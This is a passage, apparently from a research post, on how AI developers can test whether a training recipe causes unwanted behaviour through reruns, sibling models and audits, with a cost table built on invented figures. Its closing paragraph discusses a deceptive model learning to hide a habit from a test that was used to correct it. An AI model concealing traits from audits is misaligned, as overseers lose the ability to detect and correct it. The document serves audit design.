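To show that part of a recipe causes a behavior, a researcher has to change that part and compare the results. One run of each version is rarely enough. Suppose 40% of runs produce an unwanted behavior whether or not they include a new dataset. If a researcher trains one model with the dataset and one without, there is a 24% chance (0.4 · 0.6) that only the first will show the behavior, and the dataset will appear to cause it. With three models of each kind, the chance that all three trained with the dataset show the behavior and none of the others do is only 1.4%.

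Repeating only one stage of training is the way to make such a comparison that takes the least compute. It still needs a control rerun on the original data, like the one in Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, because without one, any change could come from the rerun itself.

Some effects of a training recipe may be predictable without any rerun. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how preference training would change the values of a language model with 7 billion weights, using only the training examples and measurements of internal activity. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the data shaped the outcome, but it does not show that another pretrained model would respond to the data in the same way.

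### What the remedies cost

The best remedy depends on which claim the developer needs to support. Suppose that pretraining a model costs 100 units, post-training costs 5 and an audit costs 1. These figures are invented, but pretraining is often by far the largest expense. A developer who has already audited one model and found nothing has three main options. The table assumes that the audits are free of errors and find nothing.

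| Next step | Extra cost | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Train and audit nine more models from scratch | 954 | At most 26% of the recipe's runs are bad |
| Repeat post-training nine times and audit the results | 54 | At most 26% of post-training runs from this pretrained model are bad |
| Audit the next model before release | 1 | The next model does not have the problem |

Auditing a model is the cheapest and most direct way to inform a decision about releasing it. Repeating post-training is worth the cost when a developer suspects that a habit arose in that stage or expects to repeat the stage often, but it misses any risk that comes from an unlucky pretraining run. Repeating the full training process addresses that risk, but developers can rarely afford to do this for frontier models. They can do it with smaller models if they are willing to assume that the variation is similar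 at both sizes.

One bad sibling, meaning another model trained with the same recipe, proves that the recipe can produce the problem. Dozens of clean siblings only lower the upper limit on how often it does. Auditors can use siblings that developers have already trained for other reasons, such as abandoned branches. These require no new training, but they are not a random sample of runs.

Retesting is less reliable if the developer has used the same test to correct the model. Hubinger expects that training a deceptive model until it passes would mostly teach it to hide better. An ordinary model could also learn to pass the test without losing the habit it checks for. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the finished checkpoint.
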